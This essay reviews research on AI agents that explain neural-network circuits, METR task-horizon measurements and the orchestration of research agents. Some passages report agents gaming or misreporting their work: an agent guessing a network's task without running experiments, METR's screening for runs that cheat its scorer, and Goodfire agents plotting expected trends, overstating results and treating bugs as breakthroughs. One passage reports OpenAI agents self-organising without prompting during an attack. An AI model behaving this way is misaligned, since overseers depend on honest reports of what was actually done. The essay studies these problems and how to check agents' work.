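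The agent cannot see inside a function, so it picks inputs and looks at the outputs. For example, an agent studying an artificial neuron that responds to ground transportation might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice the strong response to "car", and then try planes and boats. If it concludes that the neuron responds to road transport but not to air or sea travel, it is nearly right but has left out trains.

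The agents beat earlier methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They often missed details where a function was noisy or irregular, probably because they tried too few inputs there. Accuracy improved significantly when the researchers gave the agents relevant inputs to start from, so part of the agents' difficulty was choosing which inputs to try.

In 2024, an overlapping group of researchers built MAIA, a multimodal automated interpretability agent that used a similar loop and a set of experimental tools to study vision models. Neither project tested agents on language model circuits.

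### An agent and a one-shot procedure on six circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues ran that test on six circuits that people had already explained in published work.

| Behaviour | Model | Parts in the circuit | Groups of parts in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Mary and John sentences | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
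| Ending a war in a later year than it began | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 neuron blocks | 2 |
| Completing a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Tracking which object is in which box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary and John sentences has 18 heads here because the list omits the eight backup heads.

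The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from August 2025. One tool showed which earlier tokens a head attends to. Another, the logit lens, converted a component's output directly into scores for the next token, as if no later layers existed. A third did activation patching on any pair of prompts, and a small utility listed the position of each token. The agent studied one component at a time:

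1. It received 20 prompts, with attention and logit lens results for ten of them.
2. It wrote three to five hypotheses that fitted the results.
3. It proposed experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, often on prompts it had written itself, and a separate program ran them.
4. It repeated this until it was satisfied, then wrote a short description of the component.

This took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, using only the descriptions and their attached evidence.

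The one-shot procedure used the same model. Haklay and colleagues applied every tool to ten prompts, picked ten altered prompts at random for the patching, and gave Claude all the results at once.

Three scores measure agreement with the published accounts. For component functionality accuracy, a judge (GPT-5) reads the description of one component and picks the published group description that fits it best. The score is the share of components matched to the right group. Cluster functionality accuracy does the same with the descriptions of whole groups. Component assignment accuracy compares only the groupings. A program pairs the AI's groups with the published ones in whichever way makes the most components agree. If the published grouping splits six heads into two groups of three, and the AI puts one of those heads in the other group, the score is 5 out of 6.

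The agent and the one-shot procedure performed about equally well across the six circuits, so more autonomy gave no consistent gain. Both came fairly close to the published accounts but did not match them consistently.

### Why the tie is hard to interpret

All three measures are coarse. The two that use the judge are multiple-choice tests with two to seven options. In the box circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, the "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the text. An AI that called every head a value fetcher would match the published label for those 40. In the circuit about years, one group contains only heads and the other only neuron blocks. An agent could understand a component much better than the one-shot procedure and still get the same score.

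Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it, without tools, what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, it described the groups and listed, by layer and number, all 16 heads in five of the six published groups, with only two mistaken additions. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. Claude's memorisation was easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, although one from the one-shot procedure called a head a "name mover". Both systems still made mistakes on this circuit.

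Claude could also guess the answer. It did not recognise the box circuit and could not name any of its heads, but it sketched an algorithm broadly like the published one. Researchers have studied only a few behaviours closely, and most are simple enough that a plausible guess is often right. If a model already has a good idea of the answer, choosing its own experiments can add little. This would not hold for a network nobody has studied, which is where people would most want to use an agent.

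Some of the published labels are also doubtful. According to the published account, one head in Pythia-160M attends to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They also checked the 40 value fetchers on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. An AI that described these heads accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published labels.

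Finally, the measures give no credit for good research. In one case, the agent studied a name mover head by trying verbs other than "gave", sentences with three people, and sentences about companies. It concluded that the head picks out people and does not work for other entities, a limit that the published description does not mention. The judge would match this answer to the name movers whether or not the extra claim was true. The one-shot procedure could not run such tests.

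A plausible conclusion can also contradict the experiments behind it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes AI evaluators that check a study's code and results against a checklist. They flagged one AI-written study of the Mary and John circuit for the statement in its documentation that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, when the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. This kind of check is also a bounded task and could run after every explanation.

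### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude was reasoning from the experiments or reciting what it remembered. They corrupted the results of every experiment on the Mary and John sentences by mixing in a shuffled copy:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The experimental results are intact at $\alpha=0$ and pure noise at $\alpha=1$. The accuracy of both systems fell substantially once $\alpha$ went above 0.7, so both were using the results. If Claude were only reciting, its accuracy should hardly depend on $\alpha$.

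Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels, which could mean that Claude was filling in from memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the correct name and almost none elsewhere. At $\alpha=0.7$, the correct name keeps a weight of about 0.24, while the shuffled copy gives about 0.56 to some random token. A single prompt is therefore misleading, but over ten prompts the 0.24 falls on the correct name every time, while the 0.56 falls on different tokens. At $\alpha=0.9$, the correct name keeps only 0.08, and the pattern is much harder to see.

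### A score without expert labels

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score based on the network itself, to avoid relying on published accounts. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies. The distance between two heads is the average change in next-token probabilities from the two swaps over 40 examples.

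A standard formula, the silhouette score, then rates a grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head with $a=0.20$ and $b=0.25$ scores 0.2. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The circuit about years has only one group of heads, so this score cannot rate it.

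| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average run | One-shot, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, and the experts usually did better than both. The agent did better than the one-shot procedure on two circuits and worse on three, but except on the box circuit, the gaps between the two systems are no bigger than the variation between runs. Wrong expert labels cannot have caused this result, so it supports the earlier tie. Memorised labels don't seem to have helped much either, since Claude could list the GPT-2 small circuit from memory but still grouped its components far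 less well than the experts did.

On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher swap scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. On the fifth, Pythia-160M, there was almost no relation. On the acronyms circuit, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. A laboratory could therefore run a procedure that costs little many times and keep the grouping with the best score, though the best of 15 runs would score high partly by luck. The score rates only the groups, so a wrong description of a well-formed group would not lower it.

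### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided memorised and mistaken labels by using networks built from known programs. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small circuits with 163 components, mostly neuron blocks. Each circuit started as a short program in RASP, a language for describing computations a transformer can do. A compiler turned the program into a network, and further training made its weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The programs perform tasks such as counting, sorting and spotting spam keywords. Khan and colleagues left out two versions of the Mary and John task because a model might have memorised the answer.

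One network reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A neuron block in the first layer detects whether each letter is "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages these signals over the sequence so far.

Their agent, HyVE (hypothesise, validate, explain), gets the list of components and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It works through the components in turn:

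1. **Observe.** The model writes a plan for measuring the component, then writes and runs the code. For the neuron block above, it found that the outputs for "x" and for other letters differed by about 2.65, while the outputs for different non-"x" letters differed by only 0.04 to 0.07.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role for the component, in this case detecting "x".
3. **Validate.** It designs and runs an experiment that changes the component's activation. When HyVE replaced the block's output for "x" with its output for another letter, the network behaved almost exactly as if the letter had changed.
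4. **Revise.** If the test refutes the hypothesis, the model proposes another one. It may try three hypotheses per component, with up to five attempts at running code in each stage. It has to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

After examining all the components, HyVE assigns each one a role from a list of five, writes a one-sentence description, and infers what the whole network does. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. Khan and colleagues also had people rate two intermediate steps for 17 of the components.

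| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0 to 2, human rating) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
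| Experiment tests the hypothesis (0 to 2, human rating) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, so an AI that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are more informative, and even the best model averaged 0.59 on them, with a partly correct description counted as half.

The three stronger models nearly always drew sensible hypotheses from their observations. Most failures came later, in validation. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed, usually because of ordinary programming mistakes such as mismatched array shapes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often did not test the whole hypothesis. The experiment ratings are the least reliable figures in the table, because the two human raters agreed much less about them than about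 the descriptions.

One agent claimed that the averaging head attends mainly to the "x" positions, but it attends equally to all the positions so far. The proposed test was to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the network got worse. The network would get worse whichever description is right, so the test could show that the head matters but not that the agent's claim was wrong.

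### How much the agent's choices helped

Khan and colleagues reran HyVE without validation, so that the model's first hypothesis became its answer. The quality of descriptions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini, and by 0.01 with the other two models. Accounts of the whole task also got worse, by 10 percentage points with Claude and 14 with Gemini. Testing and revising hypotheses helped, but not by much. This version of HyVE was still not a one-shot procedure, because the model decided what to observe.

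They also compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which studied 31 of the networks with the same underlying model and information but no prescribed steps. Claude Code inferred the whole task as often as HyVE (76.7%), but it did worse on tags and descriptions, and only 69% of its code ran, against 94% for HyVE. It intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

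This is the best evidence so far for dividing explanation into prescribed steps. It also shows the danger of rewarding only the final answer. In these small networks the examples reveal a lot about the task, so an agent that skipped the experiments could describe it just as well as one that ran them.

*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a system that labels sparse autoencoder features with even less freedom. It follows nine steps, which produce and score one hypothesis about the text that activates a feature, another about the feature's effect on the output, and a third that links the two. Each type of failure has a prescribed repair. For example, if a label also fits similar texts that don't activate the feature, the system adds exclusions to the label and writes harder test prompts. It then reruns only the affected steps, and if a repair improves one score but worsens another, it returns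 to the best earlier version.

### A circuit in Llama 3 8B

The networks in AgenticInterpBench are tiny, with about two components per circuit on average. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. They chose ten components, five of which are attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt. Four of the other five look important because their outputs favour the right answer, but removing any one of them barely changes the model's accuracy. The researchers worked out each component's role by hand and included these four to see whether the agents would be misled.

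Three people rated each agent's descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of the ten right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, because it often treated a component whose output favoured the answer as the cause of that answer. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, which used small artificial networks, so a good score there was a poor guide to work on a real network. However, the test covered only one circuit, and the reference answers came from the same research team.

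One of the heads shows how choosing experiments can help. HyVE, running on Claude, first guessed that this head was a main carrier of the third number. Removing the head did nothing, so HyVE rejected that guess. It then proposed that the head was a backup for two others, and tested this by removing all three. In the researchers' own tests, removing the other two lowered accuracy from 100% to 41%, and removing this head as well lowered it to 12%. A one-shot procedure that patches one head at a time would have found the head unimportant. It could also test every pair and triple, but the number of combinations grows very quickly, so it helps to have a reason to try particular ones.

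### Causal scrubbing

Agents and people both need a way to tell whether an experiment tests the whole of a hypothesis. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a formal method for this. Unlike faithfulness, it tests claims about what information each part carries. It works as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of a computation, and match each step to a part of the network.
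2. Take an input. For each part in the diagram, replace its activation with the one from another input, chosen at random from those that should give the same value at that step if the hypothesis is right.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from unrelated inputs.
4. Repeat over many inputs and measure how well the network still performs.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should affect performance. As with faithfulness, the score is 1 if performance is unchanged and 0 if it drops to the level of a network with scrambled inputs.

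In the network that tracks the share of "x", the hypothesis is that the neuron block signals only whether a letter is "x". For "c, x, a", a program could replace the block's output at "c" with its output at a "b" from another sequence, and its output at "x" with one from a different "x". If the hypothesis is right, the final answer should still be 1/3. The answer would change if the block also passed on which letter it had read and the head used that information. HyVE's measurements suggest the hypothesis would do well on this test, since the block's outputs for the non-"x" letters are almost identical.

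Causal scrubbing is less good at catching claims that are too elaborate. To test the mistaken claim that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions, a program would replace the head's attention pattern with its pattern from another sequence with "x" in the same places. The real pattern is even in both sequences, so nothing would change and the false claim would pass. Someone has to think of the simpler hypothesis, that the positions of "x" don't affect the pattern, and test it by taking the pattern from a sequence of the same length with "x" elsewhere. This would also pass, which shows that the more elaborate claim is unnecessary.

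A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere allows no replacements, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. A laboratory that rewarded an AI for this score would therefore also need to penalise complexity and decide how heavily. The AI would also have to turn a sentence such as "this head is a backup" into a precise diagram. Khan and colleagues' agents were weakest at a similar step, turning a reasonable idea into an experiment that tests it.

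### What people still provided

In both studies, people chose the behaviour and supplied the prompts or examples, the tools and the list of components before the agent started. Haklay and colleagues took their list from the published accounts. An agent that began with the output of a search program might receive the wrong components, or general-purpose heads that have no single role in the behaviour. Neither study shows how well the agents would handle such a list.

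The researchers also decided how much each task could use results from the others. Haklay and colleagues' agent studied each component separately, and Claude then put the groups together without further experiments. HyVE's instructions listed the components it had already explained, which may have helped it recognise the backup head in Llama. On AgenticInterpBench, fees for the three commercial models averaged only $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit. Khan and colleagues see agents of this kind as assistants for now, and want failed or incomplete experiments to stay visible for people to review.

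The models in these studies are no longer the strongest. Tan and colleagues used newer ones in their feature-search benchmark, which did not cover circuits. Across the models they could compare, benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of AI capability, so stronger models would probably do better at explaining circuits too. But they mainly compared agents with experts rather than with a fixed procedure, so their results don't show whether newer models gain more from choosing their own experiments.

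Giving an agent better tools may help as much as giving it more time. *Pando* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code spent about 25.5 hours and $600, with some human intervention, trying 78 variants of an agent that interprets other models. Those models make decisions about car purchases without explaining them. Most of the gains were within the margin of error. Switching the agent's evidence from plain gradients to RelP, a better way of estimating which parts of the input matter, helped about as much as all of Claude Code's later changes combined.

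## What measured task horizons imply

The agents that explained circuits worked on one component at a time, from lists that people wrote. Whether the tasks need to be that small depends on how much work an AI can finish before it goes wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons, and many forecasts of when AI could run a whole research project start from its results.

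### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
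2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

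The curve has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $h=16$ hours and $\beta=0.83$, an agent would succeed on 85% of two-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR hires to do the tasks know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

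METR counts work as one long task only if nobody can trivially split it into independent pieces. For example, it treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, labelling a million features is a very short task done a million times, so it doesn't require longer task horizons than models have now. Explaining how the parts of a circuit work together is more like METR's typical long task, debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems.

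### The values and their limits

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

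METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using in May. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the results only weakly constrain the fitted curve, so Mythos Preview's real horizon might be 20 hours or 60. The chart also leaves out some strong models because METR has limited capacity. At that point it had published nothing for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Measurement was still a problem in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

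Cheating can also distort measured horizons, because an agent that satisfies the scoring program without doing the task looks more capable than it is. METR searches the runs for cheating with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score, so the published horizon depends partly on human judgement about what counts as cheating. Interpretability tasks have the same problem. For example, Khan and colleagues' coding agent guessed what a network did from the examples without loading the network.

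The tasks also have more complete instructions and clearer criteria for success than most real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's measured horizons are therefore a better guide to labelling features and locating circuits, which have automatic scores, than to explaining components.

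### Whether agents have a half-life

A horizon at 50% is of little use to a laboratory that needs nine answers in ten to be right, so it matters how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a very simple answer. Ord, a philosopher who also writes on AI progress, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, and that any failure ruins the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

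$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't reliably do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both days right. Under this model, cutting a task into pieces doesn't change the odds, since six ten-minute tasks in a row are exactly as risky as one hour-long task.

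The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon:

$$h_{80}=h\cdot\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32\,h$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. For Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 16 hours gives a prediction of 5.2 hours, but METR's 80% figure was only about three hours. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the real gap between the prediction and the measurement may be larger.

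Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that allowed the failure rate to change during a task:

$$P(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k=1$ this is the half-life model, and with $k$ below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model in the data had a $k$ below 1, mostly around 0.6, and $k$ hardly changed as models improved. With $k=0.6$, a 50% horizon of 16 hours gives an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, which is closer to METR's figure than the 5.2 hours that $k=1$ gives.

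The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for reliable work. It uses two readings for Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%. The half-life column uses only the first. The other two curves pass through both, so their last two rows are extrapolations.

| Success rate | Half-life | METR's type of curve | Falling failure rate ($k=0.68$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
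| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 68 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The figures for 99% are guesses. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. When Ord compared curves fitted to METR's data, the falling-rate curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve did. He slightly prefers the falling-rate curve but thinks the data aren't enough to decide between them.

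People's success rates fall more slowly on long tasks, with a $k$ of about 0.37. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put them at about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Another possible reason, which Ord points out, is that the human data combine people of different abilities. The weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones keep going, which looks like a falling failure rate. Mixing easy and hard tasks can have the same effect on the AI curves.

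METR's results for GPT-5 fit that explanation. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, so even with a perfect check and unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would complete about two-thirds of such tasks. People would have to do or redesign the others.

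### Horizons in real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour.

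In the same report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain results. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, used OpenAI's chart to estimate a horizon for unaided work in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He found that agents succeeded without intervention on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the whole period and much the same in July. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about 12 times longer. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two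 readings for Mythos Preview, would predict 97% success on a 15-minute task.

Naam says the comparison isn't like for like. The tasks and models differ, and an intervention isn't the same as a failure, since a researcher may step in to change the request or to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded. But research tasks depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code, which METR's tasks avoid on purpose. A divided pipeline would have to supply that context in writing with every task. OpenAI's figures are probably closer to what a laboratory would see if it gave its agents real interpretability work without first preparing the tasks.

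According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's research directly and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers stayed in control and used the models mainly as research assistants, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

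### When AI could do open-ended interpretability

A forecast on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, applies task horizons to interpretability. The forecaster expects open-ended interpretability research, meaning the development of new paradigms, to need horizons of 40 to 1,000 hours. If horizons double every 100 to 250 days, this gives a 66% chance that AI reaches the necessary horizon between 2027 and 2030. The forecast counts any method that uses a model's internals and outperforms tests of its behaviour alone, so it is closer to pragmatic than to ambitious interpretability. It also relies on automatic checks of progress. The forecaster hopes to get these by rewarding an AI's new methods for helping a second AI with tasks that the first has not seen.

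METR's newer measurements bring the dates forward. If a horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a target $H$ after

$$d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

months. From 16 hours in spring 2026, with a doubling time of four months, 40 hours is about five months away and 1,000 hours about 24 months. The table repeats the calculation with other starting points and doubling times.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 1,000 hours |
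|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR, 50%), spring 2026 | 4 months | Autumn 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| 16 hours (METR, 50%), spring 2026 | 7 months | Early 2027 | Late 2029 |
| 3 hours (METR, 80%), spring 2026 | 4 months | Summer 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 15 minutes (OpenAI's research tasks, 80%), July 2026 | 4 months | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The first row assumes that success half the time is good enough, that growth continues at the same pace, and that results on well-specified software tasks carry over to research in which nobody can say exactly what a good answer looks like. The third assumption is the weakest, and the last row partly drops it. That row still assumes a doubling every four months, though, and Naam saw no clear growth in the horizon it uses over seven months. Taken at face value, the first row implies that AI has already passed the lower threshold, but the test suite can't confirm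 this because it can't measure horizons above 16 hours.

The range of 40 to 1,000 hours is a guess at how long people take to invent a new approach. The forecaster adds that if several people could have done some of the work at once, only the longest stretch of sequential work should count. A 400-hour project made up of ten independent 40-hour pieces would then need a horizon of 40 hours. Dividing work well therefore lowers the horizon that an AI needs. But inventing a new way to take networks apart may well be mostly sequential, with each idea depending on the failure of the last.

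### Why keep the tasks short

Most steps in the pipeline are now shorter than the tasks models can attempt. Annotating an attribution graph takes a researcher one to two hours. The curve for Mythos Preview gives a success rate of 85% to 91% for tasks of that length, if the curve applies to this kind of work at all. An AI could plausibly attempt a whole circuit in one go, from choosing the altered prompts to writing the explanation.

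In 2023, a laboratory had to keep tasks short because models couldn't do long ones. Now it would do so because short tasks are easier to check and give an AI less reason to plan ahead. But the laboratory gives up whatever the AI could have learned by following a problem from start to finish. Competitors who don't care about the benefits of short tasks will use longer ones.

If the table of success rates is roughly right, even Mythos Preview reaches 99% success only on tasks of a few minutes. OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on about one in seven tasks shorter than 15 minutes. A laboratory that wants dependable results therefore still has to keep tasks short or check long ones very carefully. Even at 99% accuracy, 10,000 of a million feature labels would be wrong.

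### Whether an orchestrator could divide any project

Some people think these limits will soon stop mattering. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that past some horizon, an orchestrator (an AI that plans and assigns work) should be able to split a project of any length into pieces that other AIs can finish. Horizons on well-specified tasks would then "go vertical", except where the work needs a lot of computing power. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks.

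Agents have recently become much better at organising themselves. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, and that current agents create their own structures to suit the task. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to keep designing these arrangements for some time, but he wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he had been wrong, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

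Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed. He reads the experiments as showing that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, but he says he would like more data.

METR wouldn't count a project as a 1,000-hour task if an orchestrator could easily split it into independent eight-hour pieces. The claim that an orchestrator can split long projects into short tasks therefore matters only for projects that are hard to split, and splitting those is itself a long task. The orchestrator has to work out what the pieces are, notice when a result shows that the plan is wrong, and plan again. Nobody has shown that eight hours is enough for that in interpretability, where people don't yet know what the pieces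 of a complete explanation would be.

Dividing a task may also make failure more likely. If an agent's failure rate really falls as it gets further into a task, each new agent starts again at the stage where failure is most likely. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and $k=0.6$ would finish an eight-hour task 63% of the time. Eight such agents doing an hour each, all of whom have to succeed, would finish it only 35% of the time. A check after each hour that catches 90% of errors, with independent retries, would raise this to about 89%. An orchestrator that divides work without good checks may therefore do worse than a single agent. If the failure rate appears to fall only because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, dividing the work wouldn't lower the success rate, but it wouldn't raise it without checks either.

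The commenter's guess is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's data. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers had agents that could run in parallel and start further agents, but people still stepped in on most of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Perhaps the orchestrators were not good enough yet, or perhaps the claim does not cover these tasks because they were loosely specified, as most interpretability questions are.

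An orchestrator would change the incentives as well as the length of the work. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Each agent's learning then depends on the group's success, so this training is much closer to end-to-end scoring than to separate scoring. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams without prompting during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and some made sacrifices for the group. A laboratory that relied on such agents to divide its interpretability research would be using the kind of training that dividing the research is supposed to avoid.

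## What humans supply when they keep the direction of research

To divide research well, an orchestrator would have to choose the questions, decide which results to believe and notice when a line of work has failed. In the proposal, people keep these jobs. Some companies already work this way, and a few experiments have compared agents given different amounts of human direction.

### Agents at an interpretability company

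Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes how the interpretability company used agents in its own research for several months. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, works in a notebook, which holds code, results and notes together and keeps a large model loaded between experiments. An agent that runs ordinary scripts can spend minutes loading a model, hit a trivial error and have to start again.

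In an early test, the researchers gave Scribe a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, along with the genome of the bacterium E. coli, and asked it to find interesting features. One of the features it picked is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire's researchers and their partners had already found that feature and described it in a preprint, so the agent may have known what to look for. Agents' broad knowledge also helps. Evo 2 behaves differently when it reaches the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, which an agent recognises as the codes that mark the end of a protein, though a specialist in AI might not.

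Goodfire's agents also tended towards optimism. Some took shortcuts, such as plotting the trend they expected when they could not download the data. Some presented negative results too positively, for example by highlighting the one input in 100 that worked. Others mistook bugs for breakthroughs, accepting 100% accuracy from an obviously flawed experiment. A software agent can run a test suite to check whether it has succeeded, but a research agent has to judge when an experiment is finished and whether to believe the result. Goodfire expects many of these habits to fade as models improve, and meanwhile uses a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

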